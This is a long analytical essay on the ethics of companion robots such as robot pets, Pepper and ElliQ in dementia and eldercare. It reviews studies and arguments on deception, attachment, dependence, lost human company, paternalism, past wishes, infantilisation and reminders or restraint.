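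Norway's official advice is less definite than Sweden's. Its dementia strategy asks staff to respect how people experience the world but doesn't say whether staff may deceive them. In *Following Their Realities*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked caregivers in a Confucian country about deception by robots. Their title closely resembles the Swedish care workers' talk of "following" residents.

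When staff keep up a fiction for a resident, they involve colleagues who never agreed to it. If a ward treats a robot dog as a resident's pet, a new care worker who objects to lying must either join in or risk upsetting the resident. Care homes could ease this conflict by recording in the care plan how to introduce the robot, what to say if the resident asks whether it is alive, and what to do when it breaks.

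## Attachment, dependence and time with other people

Attachment to a companion robot, harmful dependence on it and the loss of human company can each occur without the others, though critics often treat them as one problem. The Swedish resident who took her robot dog everywhere was evidently attached to it, and the nurse who expected "chaos" without it thought the resident also depended on it. Neither her attachment nor the nurse's opinion shows whether she spent less time with people because she had the dog.

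Attachment is the easiest to establish. A person is attached to a robot if she keeps it beside her, looks for it when it is gone or says she would miss it. She depends on it harmfully only if the attachment leaves her worse off, for example because she can't settle without the robot, puts its supposed needs before her own or trusts its advice too readily. Distress when somebody takes the robot away isn't enough to show harmful dependence, since people also grieve for dogs and we don't usually conclude that they should never have had one.

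To show that robots displace human company, researchers would have to count visits, calls and conversations before and after a robot arrives, and do the same for similar people without one. They would also have to study relatives and care homes as well as users. A user may lose interest in other people, but even if she never touches the robot, her relatives may visit less because they think she has company, or her care home may employ fewer staff.

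### One-sided bonds

Many critics object to attachment to a robot because the robot can't return it. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz argued in 2011 that people need very little encouragement to become attached, and may do so even when the robot does nothing to prompt it (reported in van Maris, Zook and colleagues, *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, 2020). If he is right, designers can't prevent attachment just by leaving out features that encourage it.

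Sherry Turkle worries about how easy relationships with companion robots are. A robot dog, for example, never soils the carpet. *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* (Donath, 2018) reports that many owners of AIBO, Sony's first robot dog, said they loved their pet and also liked being able to turn it off when they went on holiday. The fear is that people who get used to affection without demands will lose patience with the demands of partners, friends and animals.

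In reply, Judith Donath suggests that compassion is a practice that grows stronger with use, rather than a fixed stock that runs out. She imagines a child at a family gathering feeding a Tamagotchi, the key-ring pet that "dies" if its owner neglects it. One parent tells the child to put the toy away and talk to her grandmother, while another lets her carry on because she is learning to look after something.

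The second parent may be right about compassion, but time is limited, and the child still isn't talking to her grandmother. Turkle's argument also seems to fit the child better than the grandmother, because it describes habits that form over years and could harm the many relationships a young person has ahead. A widow of 85 learned long ago how to put up with other people, and her problem is more likely to be that few of them visit.

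Donath shares part of Turkle's concern. People have always grown fond of cars, knives and worn-in jeans, but they had to imagine the personality themselves. Sony's engineers made AIBO pause before some of its responses as if it were thinking, so the owner only has to go along with the illusion. Donath still calls AIBO "innocent" because its inventors only wanted people to like it and play with it. She is more worried about robots that use the same affection to sell things.

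### Eight sessions with Pepper

Van Maris and colleagues are among the few researchers who have followed older people's attachment to a robot over time. They recruited 17 people from two retirement villages and analysed results from 14, aged 61 to 90, none of whom had reported dementia. Over four weeks, each person sat opposite Pepper, a humanoid robot, for eight sessions of five to eight minutes. Pepper taught them about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. An experimenter prompted its lines by hand because its speech recognition wasn't good enough.

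Ten participants met two versions of Pepper, for four sessions each. The neutral version spoke evenly. The emotive version raised its voice, chin and arms at happy moments, and spoke lower and more slowly at sad ones. Half of the participants met the two versions in the opposite order, so that the same version didn't always benefit from familiarity. Four more participants, the control group, met only the neutral Pepper.

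The researchers wanted to know whether the displays of emotion deceived people and whether people grew more attached to the robot. They measured deception indirectly. If people rated the emotive Pepper as more intelligent or more of a social being, its behaviour might have misled them. To measure attachment, they adapted a questionnaire about attachment to objects, in which participants rated nine statements from 1 to 5. Participants answered it after the fourth and eighth sessions, and again at a final meeting without the robot.

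The emotional displays made no clear difference to how the ten people rated Pepper or how attached they were to it. As a group, the ten saw Pepper as more of a social being than the control group did, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). It could easily be due to chance, because the control group had four members and the researchers compared the groups on more than a dozen scales.

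Average attachment was low to medium and didn't rise, although van Maris and colleagues had expected it to. Two people scored about 4 out of 5 when first asked and stayed there. The high-attachment group, which consisted of only these two people, reported more trust in the robot than the low-attachment group (3.75 against 2.75), as one would expect if attachment leads to overreliance.

In the interviews at the end, four people said they would miss Pepper, although two of them had scored low on attachment. (The paper's discussion gives the figure as 36%, which would be five people, but it also says that half of them scored low, which is possible with four people but not five.) Perhaps the two low scorers would miss the outing more than the robot. Three people thought that Pepper had been emotionally deceptive, and all three found this acceptable. Two of them were the two highly attached people,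 so recognising the deception evidently didn't stop them from getting attached.

Van Maris and colleagues suggest that older adults may not be distressed if such a robot breaks or goes away. This is weak reassurance about companion robots, because each participant spent only about an hour in total with Pepper, hearing a lesson about monuments, and 13 of them had partners and said they weren't lonely. The critics are worried about people who live alone with a robot that asks how they slept. Two people in 14 became strongly attached even under the study's conditions. It would be more useful to know what kind of people become attached, but a study this small can't answer that.

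### Distress at a robot's needs

For the same reason, the recorded cases of harm are worth reading individually. In *Robot companion cats for people at home with dementia* (2021), Pike, Picking and Cunningham offered Joy for All cats to 12 people living near their university in Wales. Four turned the cat down, including a woman who found it so "spooky" that somebody had to hide the box. Three more died or went into hospital before the study ended. The researchers interviewed the remaining five and their families after two weeks and again after three months.

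One of the five became anxious whenever the cat meowed. She kept asking her daughter if it was all right, and her daughter thought she didn't know what to do when it cried. The family switched it off, but the woman still kept the silent cat beside her on the sofa at all times. Her daughter described it as "like an anchor for her". She remained attached to the cat and comforted by it without the meowing that had upset her.

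This woman seems to be the person with the meowing cat in Koh and colleagues' review, and Wang and colleagues cite Pike's study for distress at needs that people couldn't meet, so these are probably not three independent findings. Wang and colleagues do describe other people who responded in a similar way, such as a man who thought his robot cat was in pain when it rolled over, asked it what was wrong and tried to help it sit up.

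A robot's apparent needs are also part of its appeal. *The Usability and Impact of a Low-Cost Pet Robot for Older Adults*, an analysis of customer reviews of the same cat, found that 500 of 1,327 reviews mentioned activities such as holding, brushing or talking to it, which gave people something to look after. One reviewer's mother had stopped looking for her children at night since she got the cat. Families wrote many of these reviews, and people who like a product enough to review it aren't a representative sample. Still, tending to a need she can meet, like brushing a cat, is plausibly better for her than searching in vain for her children.

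Whether a robot's apparent need helps or harms a person seems to depend on whether she thinks she can satisfy it. She can respond to the robot cat's purr by stroking it, but nothing she does will reliably stop it meowing. A carer who notices the problem can mute the cat and leave its movement on. This would be harder with Hyodol, because neediness is part of the doll's character.

### Taking the robot away

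According to Wang and colleagues, *Do Robot Pets Decrease Agitation in Dementia Patients?* (Thunberg, Rönnqvist and Ziemke, 2020) reports that a person with dementia screamed and went looking for a robot dog when it was taken away for cleaning and a battery change.

The scream is good evidence of attachment, but it is less clear what else it shows. The person may have felt unable to cope without the dog, or may have feared that somebody was hurting it. Wang and colleagues' reading is closer to the second, since they list the episode under empathy. An identical spare, like the one Swedish staff used for the resident who took hers everywhere, might help someone who can't cope without the dog. If the person feared for the dog, it might be enough to let them watch. Before calling this harmful dependence, one would also want to know how long the distress lasted and whether the person had been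 calmer or more upset in the months before the dog came.

Researchers have differed on whether and how to take robots back from participants. Van Maris and colleagues gave each participant a photograph of themselves with Pepper and a number to ring if they wanted to see it again, because they thought it would be unethical to study attachment and then offer no way to renew contact. Pike and colleagues let people keep their robot cats because removing them might have been distressing, and accepted that a gift could make the families' answers more favourable. In the Australian trial, some residents were angry that Paro was taken away after each session.

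### When the maker withdraws the robot

Owners can also lose a robot when its maker stops supporting it. Sony stopped making AIBO, its robot dog, in 2006 and ended support in 2014. Private repairers then fixed the dogs with parts from "deceased" ones. In 2015, 19 AIBOs lay on the altar of a 450-year-old temple in Chiba Prefecture, each with a tag giving its family and home town, while the head priest prayed for them.

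The owners knew that AIBO wasn't alive, as Donath points out, and Japan has a tradition of farewell rites for useful objects, including broken needles and spectacles. The funeral therefore isn't proof that the owners were deluded or damaged. It shows that people can mourn a robot without any false belief about it, so honest labelling doesn't protect anyone from this kind of loss.

Sony brought the dog back in 2018 as Aibo. In June 2026 the company announced that it would stop selling Aibo in Japan once stocks ran out but would continue to provide parts and repairs, according to The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). For people who already own an Aibo, the end of sales matters less than how long Sony will keep repairing it. Owners of the first AIBO could get repairs for about eight years after sales ended.

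A talking companion can disappear suddenly if its maker closes. Moxie, a children's robot, used a language model to hold conversations and needed a constant connection to its maker's online service. The maker, Embodied, announced in late 2024 that it was closing for financial reasons, which meant that Moxie would lose its main function. Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* warned that to a regular user it would seem as if a close companion had died. Parents had to explain this to their children. If the same thing happened to a companion for someone with dementia, a relative or care worker might have to explain it every day because the person might not remember.

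Robot pets that need no connection are safer in this respect. Joy for All cats break one at a time, and a family can replace one with another that looks just like it. An ElliQ owner could also lose hers if the company closed, a state ended its contract, or she fell behind on the payments. Fortune (2023) reported a purchase price of $250 plus $30 a month. Agencies that give connected robots to isolated people could at least ask the maker for a notice period and a plan for the last weeks of service.

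### Whether robots replace human company

In 2012 Amanda and Noel Sharkey listed reduced human contact among the main ethical risks of using robots to care for older people. They also thought a robot might relieve isolation and give people more chances to talk, both to it and to each other. The disagreement since then has mostly been about which effect is larger.

Pike and colleagues found that several families talked more once the cat arrived. One woman had withdrawn almost completely from her husband and carers, and often called out in the evenings. She crooned to the cat when it meowed, and her carers talked to her about it. "It's funny though, that the cat reaches her where we can't always," her granddaughter said. Families kept talking about the cats for at least the three months between interviews, so the novelty of the first week wasn't the only reason.

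In another family, a woman's behaviour improved so much that a clinician who had raised the possibility of residential care decided she could stay where she was. Her relatives gave the cat much of the credit. They may be right, but her condition could have improved for other reasons, and she was not compared with anyone who didn't have a cat.

The same study contains the best example of what critics fear. A woman who lived alone used to ring her daughter "all the time in the evenings", but did so less after she got the robot. Her daughter was pleased that she now "has someone with her all the time". Measured by phone calls, the robot displaced human contact. But many of those calls had been about a real cat that the woman used to let out and then search the streets for. If she rang because she was frightened for the cat, calling less is a relief to her. If the cat was an excuse to hear her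 daughter's voice, she has lost some of that contact. Neither the interviews nor the number of calls can show which was the case.

Measurements are scarce. In Wang and colleagues' review, 16 of the 26 studies reported that people communicated more or joined in more activities, but only one reported a statistically significant improvement in communication. That study had three participants and used the remotely operated Telenoid, so they were talking to a person through a machine. Its result is not evidence that a robot cat gets people talking. Helpers also sat in on most of the sessions in the review, and some of the extra conversation was surely with them.

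Much less is known about the effects on staff. According to Linköping University (2024), Sofia Thunberg's doctoral thesis found that 52% of Swedish municipalities use robot animals, mostly in dementia care homes. It also found that nobody had evaluated how they affect staff's work or whether residents benefit. In *It is a matter of convenience*, a study of technology in Swedish eldercare, one participant said that robotic cats calm and occupy people and added, "We get a calmer working environment."

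If robot pets make afternoons calmer, care workers could have time to sit with residents, or a manager could decide that the unit needs one fewer worker. Comparing staff rosters and records of how long people spent with each other before and after the robots arrived would show which happens more often. Robot pets probably save little labour because they need so much help from staff, but a manager might cut the post before finding that out.

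### ElliQ as a companion for people living alone

These worries are strongest for ElliQ, because Intuition Robotics built it for people who live alone and are already isolated. One user, Niemiec, told Fortune (2026) that "you feel like a dummy at first", but then "it's like you have somebody living with you". That sounds like a substitute for a person, but ElliQ also lets users play online bingo with hundreds of other older adults, so some of the company it provides is human.

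ElliQ's maker presents the robot as a link to other people. In AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, the company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, describes a woman who kept telling ElliQ that she felt unwell. The robot asked if it could inform her contact person, and she went to hospital, where doctors treated her for a urinary infection that had turned into sepsis. Skuler concludes that "ElliQ can save lives". Relying on the robot helped this woman, but the anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, or how often owners tell the robot about a symptom instead of telling a relative.

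Most of the published information about ElliQ comes from people with a stake in it. New York State's ageing office began a pilot in 2022 and claimed "two years of success" in the title of its 2024 report. The office is not a neutral judge, since it chose the device and gave it to its own clients. Skuler and Gili Ilan, the company's product lead, co-wrote a 2024 journal article on ElliQ's progress against loneliness. AARP mentions an eight-week study by the MIT Media Lab in which companion robots improved personal growth, self-acceptance and overall wellbeing among 70 older Americans. These results come from outside the company, but a person could score higher on all three measures while seeing less of her friends.

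*Building a companion* (2026), an August preprint by Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how the company thinks about dependence. It examines the company's code of ethics principle by principle. Skuler and Ilan, two of its seven authors, helped write the documents it analyses, though a medical research foundation paid for the work. The paper doesn't report what happened to any users, and it states that long-term datasets on older adults' use of AI tools don't yet exist.

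Under the principle "Human Connection First", the code commits ElliQ to encouraging contact with other people, for instance by suggesting a phone call to a friend. To avoid overreliance, the robot also limits how often it approaches its owner each day, though the code doesn't specify the limit. Berlinger and colleagues go further and recommend that companion robots "time-limit engagement". This is a different safeguard, because a robot that rarely speaks first can still be available to a lonely man who talks to it all day, and his dependence would show in the conversations he starts. The code also includes a promise never to use the relationship to sell people more products, but a monthly fee already gives the company a reason to hope that owners won't want to give up the robot.

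Berlinger and colleagues emphasize authenticity most. At a minimum, ElliQ must present itself as a robot, never claim to be human, and remind an owner who seems confused. They also want authenticity to mean that the owner can trust the relationship "as it deepens over time", because the robot is honest about itself and supports goals she has chosen.

The minimum is worth having and goes well beyond what most toy animals offer. It does less about dependence, since AIBO's owners and the two people who became attached to Pepper knew these were robots. It also doesn't rule out every misleading signal, such as ElliQ dipping its head as if ashamed. Berlinger and colleagues call the robot "she" throughout to reflect its voice and persona, which shows how naturally people still treat it as a character despite the disclaimer.

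As an owner's relationship with a robot deepens, the owner is likely to check its advice less. Van Maris and colleagues found tentative evidence, in a small sample, that people who are attached to a robot trust it more. If they do, that trust has to be justified by how good the robot's advice is and whose interests it serves, not by how long they have lived together.

Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, could help to show whether the robot changes how much time owners spend with other people. ElliQ sets up phone and video calls, so the company should be able to see whether owners make more calls over time and whether they also start more conversations with the robot. With the owners' permission, outside researchers could compare those records with interviews and with a group still waiting for a robot. They would have to ask about visits separately, because ElliQ's records wouldn't show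 whether friends had stopped coming.

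## Paternalism and who decides for a person with dementia

Paternalism means interfering with or bypassing a person's choice for that person's good. A son acts paternalistically if he sets up ElliQ in his mother's kitchen for her benefit after she has told him she doesn't want it. He hasn't deceived her, since she knows what the device is, but he has overridden a decision that was hers to make, even if it cheers her up.

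### Soft and hard paternalism

Soft paternalism is acting for someone whose choice is not competent, perhaps because they lack an important fact or can't weigh the options. Hard paternalism is overriding a competent choice. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thought, a bystander may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the danger and wants to cross anyway, pulling him back is hard paternalism, which many liberal philosophers reject outright.

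Giving someone a robot cat can be soft paternalism, hard paternalism, or neither. If a woman sees her neighbour's robot cat and asks her daughter for one, the daughter is not being paternalistic by providing it. A care worker who lays the cat on the lap of a man who can no longer express a preference is practising soft paternalism. Eva, the Swedish resident who called the robot cat "too childish", understood what it was and gave a reason for refusing. Assuming she had the capacity to make this decision, it would have been hard paternalism for staff to keep bringing the cat back for her own good.

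Deception can make hard paternalism look like consent. If a competent woman would refuse a robot but accepts one because staff let her think it is a kitten, she has not consented to the robot. Virginia Kellner's case is less clear. She chose her robot herself, but didn't know that it came from a programme against loneliness. Whether this bypassed her choice depends on whether she would have minded.

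Some reasons for giving a robot to someone with dementia aren't paternalistic, because they don't concern that person's good. The participant in the Swedish eldercare study who welcomed "a calmer working environment" was describing a benefit to staff. A home that gives residents robots mainly to keep the day room quiet needs a justification other than the residents' own good.

Soft paternalism is easier to justify than hard, but carers can still choose badly. The 22 Irish care professionals and managers interviewed for *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* all wanted to match robot pets to a resident's life history, including whether she liked animals and which ones. One manager remembered a man who had connected with nobody, yet shared his banana with a wild cat outside. The manager was sure the man would not have connected with a robot in that way.

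### Eight ways to overcome a refusal

People with dementia often refuse showers, food, tablets and unfamiliar devices. In *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, Nordgren (2017) argues that carers should normally accept a refusal. They may eventually have to press someone to eat or wash, because survival, health or hygiene depends on it. Assistive technology is usually a potentially useful extra, so he allows less pressure to use it, and even less if the person has to pay for the device.

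He ranks eight ways of changing a person's refusal into agreement, from the gentlest to the most forceful. His examples are mostly alarms and sensors, but he also gives a view on robots that applies if the robot is in the person's best interest.

| Method | Example | Acceptable for a robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised information | Explain the device at a level the person can follow | Yes |
| Rephrasing the question | Say that it is "just a test" and ask whether she would like to try it | Yes |
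| Rational persuasion | Argue that a fall sensor will bring help quickly | Yes |
| Nudging | Present the device as something the service always provides | Yes |
| Incentive | Promise that her children will send chocolates if she uses a video screen | Perhaps |
| Appeal to authority | Say that the doctor has ordered it | Perhaps |
| Deception | Lay a new floor without mentioning the sensors in it | No |
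| Coercion | Make someone carry a GPS tag | No |

Nordgren calls nudging a weak kind of paternalism, because it changes how carers present the options but leaves the person free to choose between them. "Weak" here describes the amount of pressure. A nudge can work on a competent person, so it isn't necessarily soft paternalism in the sense above.

Some of the rankings are doubtful. Nordgren counts rephrasing the question as fully respectful of autonomy, but saying "just a test" is deception if the carer intends to leave the device in place. He also thinks that deceiving people about robots wouldn't work yet because the machines don't look or behave enough like humans, but a robot cat only has to pass for a cat, and some residents do take it for one. He argues more convincingly that nobody needs to trick or force a person into accepting a robot if a human carer could give more help instead.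 A home that is short of carers may not have that alternative, but the robot still isn't essential.

### Assent and dissent

Consent is the informed agreement of someone with capacity. A person without capacity can still assent, or go along willingly, for example by reaching for the robot seal. She can also dissent by pushing it away or becoming upset.

For *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* (2019), Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues interviewed 20 professionals in Switzerland, Germany and Italy, most of them doctors or neuropsychologists. Some proposed treating signs of distress as a withdrawal of earlier consent, which means staff would have to keep watching for them. One said that people with dementia can decide only for the present moment, but that "I don't like this robot" is still a decision that others must respect.

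For robot pets this seems right, because a resident who refuses one loses little and can try again tomorrow. Assent is harder to interpret. If a woman strokes a robot cat believing it is alive, her pleasure is good evidence that she likes having it on her lap, but not that she would accept it if she knew it was a machine. Cuddling a doll also doesn't show that she agrees to it recording her. Assent may therefore be enough for a furry robot that stores no data, if carers have no reason to think she would have objected. For a doll that sends information to a welfare worker, someone with legal authority has to decide as well.

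One Irish care professional described a woman who kept getting up to fetch milk for her robot pet, although she couldn't safely walk to the kitchen alone, and who got irritated when staff stopped her. A device meant to comfort her had led staff to restrict her movements. In a few homes, staff discussed such problems as a team and gradually withdrew robots from residents whose attachment disrupted their daily routine. Residents can object to losing a robot, too. Withdrawing one is also paternalistic and needs at least as good a reason as introducing it did.

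### Margo and the authority of past wishes

In the hardest cases, a person's present wishes conflict with those they had before dementia. The standard example is Margo, a 55-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She carried mystery novels around but seemed to open them at random. She kept painting the same simple shapes and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

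The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin added an imaginary detail in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Suppose that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get after developing dementia. She now has an illness that doctors could easily cure. Dworkin argued that they should respect the document:

1. People have experiential interests in enjoying their lives, and critical interests in living by their own convictions about what makes a life good.
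2. Margo can still enjoy things, but can no longer form or revise convictions about her life as a whole.
3. Autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to such convictions.
4. Her last competent wishes therefore keep their authority, and treating her would violate her autonomy even though she is happy.

Dworkin called this precedent autonomy, the authority of wishes a person formed before losing the capacity to decide. He accepted that doctors might find it too cruel to let Margo die, but he thought they should then admit that they were overriding her autonomy out of compassion.

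Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people take life a day at a time and don't care whether their lives form a coherent whole. People who sign such documents may also know little about dementia, and by the time they could find it more bearable than they feared, they can no longer change their minds. Above all, the doctors have a contented woman in front of them, and the person who signed the document won't experience any benefit from her death. Dresser thought that policy should protect the patient who exists now.

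The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska challenged Dworkin's second premise in 1999. She argued that many people with dementia can still value something, in the sense that they think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. They may need help to act on their values, but they still have some autonomy.

### A man who hated pretence

Consider a man who hated pretence all his life. He wouldn't let his children believe in Father Christmas, and he used to say he would rather be miserable than fooled. He now has dementia and loves a robot cat, which he takes for a real one.

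On Dworkin's theory, the man's dislike of illusion was a critical interest, so the robot cat makes his life worse by his own standards however happy it makes him. Dresser's argument supports letting him keep the cat, since he isn't embarrassed and would miss it. Jaworska would want to know what he values now, and if he takes pride in looking after the cat, he gets more from it than a pleasant sensation.

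Much less is at stake here than in Margo's case. If doctors follow Margo's document, she dies, whereas a man who never receives a robot cat misses some pleasant afternoons, and a visiting dog might provide others. The case for following his past wishes is therefore stronger than in Dworkin's own example, at least until someone gives him the cat. Once he loves it, taking it away would hurt him, and he might not understand why it was taken.

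The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which Nordgren quotes, holds that neither past nor present wishes automatically come first. It considers how strong the wishes are, how important the decision is and how much distress is involved. The man's objection to being fooled was strong, but the decision is fairly small and removing the robot cat would probably cause him a lot of distress, so on balance he should keep it.

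Carers can still respect his old principle. He objected above all to other people making a fool of him, and they can avoid that by telling him the cat is a robot when they offer it, answering honestly if he asks and never claiming that it is hungry. He may still think the cat is alive, but nobody will have tried to make him think so. Nordgren adopts an idea from the philosopher George Agich that supports this approach. Agich thinks that respecting the autonomy of people who depend heavily on others means helping them keep their sense of who they are. For this man, that includes having honest people around him.

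But if he had written, "Don't give me a robot animal, even if I seem to enjoy it," he would have foreseen this situation, and a home that had read his statement shouldn't have introduced the cat.

### Putting wishes in writing

Most of the professionals whom Wangmo and colleagues interviewed favoured advance directives about technology. One suggested that healthy people could state whether they would want somebody to be able to find them if they developed dementia and got lost in a forest.

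In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act lets people make binding advance decisions, but only to refuse medical treatment. A robot cat for company is unlikely to count as treatment, so a written wish about one probably isn't binding. Whoever decides in the person's best interests must still consider the person's past and present wishes, particularly any relevant statements they wrote while they had capacity. People can also appoint an attorney, such as a daughter who knows what they think of machines, to make welfare decisions for them.

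It is hard to know in advance what to write. In a survey of US adults by Berridge and colleagues, 16 people commented that if they had dementia, they wouldn't care or have an opinion about how others used talking robots with them. Others said it would depend on how advanced their dementia was or whether they could still speak. A useful statement would therefore include reasons as well as instructions. "I can't stand being lied to" would help a carer decide about an unfamiliar device more than "no robots" would. The statement would also cover who may see any recordings and what carers should do if the person later seems to want the opposite.

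### The charge of infantilising adults

Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) also listed infantilisation as a risk, and the concern is understandable, since the Joy for All pets began as toys. In *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020) report that a care resident's son said his father wasn't the type to cuddle a soft toy. Some of the Irish staff who had never used a robot pet thought one might be infantilising for residents without cognitive difficulties.

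To infantilise someone is to deny them an adult's standing, for instance by using baby talk or making choices they could make themselves. Nordgren points out that speaking to older people as if they were small children can itself provoke a refusal. Plenty of adults keep a teddy bear, and owning something soft doesn't make them childish. Giving residents robot pets therefore doesn't necessarily infantilise them, and a care home that has no robots can still do so.

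One professional interviewed by Wangmo and colleagues defended robot cats by comparing their users to a small child playing with a toy car, and said that the main thing is for the person to feel comfortable. This comes close to the attitude that critics fear. Parents choose a toddler's toys partly because she has few settled tastes, but a resident of 85 has had a lifetime to form hers. A carer who ignores those tastes is treating her like a toddler, even if she enjoys the cat.

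People may also feel ashamed of a robot even when nobody has treated them badly. *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, which examines how older adults see assistive robots, summarises a study with 25 older adults, another two older adults with dementia, and 17 care partners. Participants liked the idea of a robot that could express emotions, but saw stigma as a barrier, including the worry that using one in public would look childish. A carer can easily ask whether someone would rather have the robot in her own room.

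### Robots that remind, report or restrain

A robot can be paternalistic even if it is honest about what it is. In a 2014 paper on robot carers, Sorell and Draper proposed a framework for older people who have capacity, particularly those living alone. They listed six values that a robot might serve: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. Autonomy has priority when these conflict, so an older person with capacity may take risks that worry her children, as a younger adult may, and the robot shouldn't be used to stop her.

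A reminder that someone has asked for is not paternalistic, and can give them more control. Health professionals made this point in *The expected benefits of using social robots*. One thought that a resident who could ask a robot when her next catheter change was due would have some peace of mind, and might start reminding the staff. Others wanted a robot to announce bingo half an hour beforehand, because residents who hear about it at seven in the morning have forgotten by the afternoon.

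Reminders become pressure when the person has already said no. Suppose a man with capacity skips a water tablet because he is going to the theatre and doesn't want to keep leaving his seat. One reminder is useful in case he forgot. If the robot repeats it every ten minutes until he gives in, its maker has built hard paternalism into the schedule. Hyodol's affectionate reminders apply a different pressure, because its owner may feel she is disappointing a grandchild. An off switch helps only if the owner can find it and her relatives don't turn the reminders back on.

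If the robot also tells the man's daughter about the missed tablet, he loses some privacy as well. Under Sorell and Draper's ordering, he should decide whether she hears about it. ElliQ followed this principle when it asked the woman who had sepsis for permission before informing her contact person. Nordgren gives the example of an alarm that alerts relatives when someone with dementia walks beyond a set boundary. The alarm could save the person's life if they get lost, but it would also alert the family whenever they went to the pub.

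People's willingness to share data depends on who receives it. In Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users*, about 80% of the 1,122 actual or potential users of home-care robots surveyed in Japan would share data such as vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40–50% would share them with robotics companies. A single consent form covering every recipient would hide this difference. Participants in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* wanted both users and caregivers to control a robot's sensors and privacy settings. This leaves open who prevails if a mother switches the microphone off and her son switches it back on. Sorell and Draper would side with the mother as long as she has capacity.

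Restraint is the most serious case. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) accepted that a robot might prevent accidents, for example by turning off a cooker that someone had left on. But they warned that if designers let robots stop people from doing other risky things, older people could end up as prisoners in their own homes. Turning off a forgotten cooker is soft paternalism, since the person who left it on presumably doesn't want a fire. Blocking the door to stop her going out in the snow is hard paternalism if she understands the danger.

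Sorell and Draper's framework covers only people with capacity, so it doesn't settle what to do if she doesn't understand. The Mental Capacity Act allows carers to restrain someone without capacity only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm, and only in proportion to how likely and serious the harm is. A robot at a front door would have to judge all of this from its sensors. It would also have to distinguish a woman searching for her dead husband from one going to meet a friend, and a mistake could trap someone inside during a fire. It is much safer for the robot to call a person who can talk to her.

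A robot doesn't have to respond to every lapse. The caregivers in *Stakeholder Insights* often noticed that someone was disoriented and deliberately did nothing. A woman who thinks it is Tuesday when it is Thursday may need no correction, and a machine that corrected her every time would soon become hard to bear.

### What people say they would accept

Surveys of what people want for themselves can guide carers when someone has left no instructions. Berridge and colleagues conducted the most relevant one in June 2020 through an online research panel based in Oregon, and analysed answers from 825 US adults with an average age of 64. Respondents saw pictures of ElliQ and another talking device, then imagined that they had dementia and rated how comfortable they would be with their main supporter "letting you believe that an artificial companion is a real human".

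| Response | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncomfortable | 35.7% | 48.9% | 43.6% |
| Somewhat uncomfortable | 28.0% | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 24.5% | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| Very comfortable | 11.8% | 6.9% | 8.8% |

Of all respondents, 69.3% were uncomfortable, as were 73% of those aged 65 and over. The supporter in the question leaves a false belief in place without telling a lie. Many care workers would permit that with a robot pet, as would Wang and colleagues' advice on going along with a resident. Most respondents rejected it for a talking companion, so a carer who doesn't know the views of someone with dementia should probably assume that they would object to mistaking the companion for a human.

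The result doesn't transfer easily to robot pets. Someone might be horrified at the thought of confiding in a machine she took for a woman, yet not mind mistaking a toy cat for a real one. ElliQ isn't supposed to pass as human either. The sample was also about 95% white and unusually well educated. About a quarter of respondents reported memory problems and were no more or less comfortable than the others. However, the survey did not recruit people living with dementia.

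*Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* also reports objections to a false human identity. Older people and carers considered giving the humanoid robot Pepper the voice of a loved one, and one older person said, "That would deceive me, I don't want that." Participants wanted the robot to be itself and keep its funny way of speaking.

Younger adults considering robot pets for other people were much less worried. Bradwell and colleagues surveyed 67 visitors to an exhibition on intimacy, with an average age of 28, after they had handled Paro, a Joy for All cat and dog, and the robot dinosaur Pleo. Asked an open question, 40 reported no ethical concerns and only four mentioned deception. On a scale of concern from 1 to 7, deception averaged 3.44, infantilisation 3.45, use for carers' convenience 3.98, and unequal access for poorer people 4.72, the highest score. Thirty-nine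 would have bought a robot for an older relative, while one visitor who wouldn't wrote, "They can decide themselves."

These visitors resemble the people who buy robot pets for parents and grandparents, so their answers help predict what families will do, but they are poor evidence of what the recipients would want. The visitors also differed from Berridge's respondents in age, in the robot they considered and in whether they were answering for themselves, so nobody can tell which of these explains why the two groups' answers differed. Only 11 visitors had a relative with dementia. Bradwell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in ethical concerns between them and the other visitors, but the result was borderline (p = 0.051), and such a small sample can't show that the groups agree.

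Care staff are closer to the residents, but they also benefit when residents are calm. Only seven of the 22 Irish participants in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* had used a robot pet with residents, and none of the seven reported worrying that residents treated the pets as real. One care professional disagreed and wanted to introduce the pet as a robot wherever possible, because a resident who thought it was alive might become distressed that it never ate or drank. Staff may stop worrying about deception because they see that it does little harm or because they get used to it, and interviews at one point in time can't show which.

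The professionals in the 2019 study by Wangmo and colleagues disagreed about the ethics of using robots. A doctor who claimed to be "unbelievably honest" felt that using them meant deceiving people and linked the issue to dignity. Another participant saw no ethical problem if the person felt comfortable. The study's twenty interviews can show the reasons for each view, but not how common those views are among professionals.

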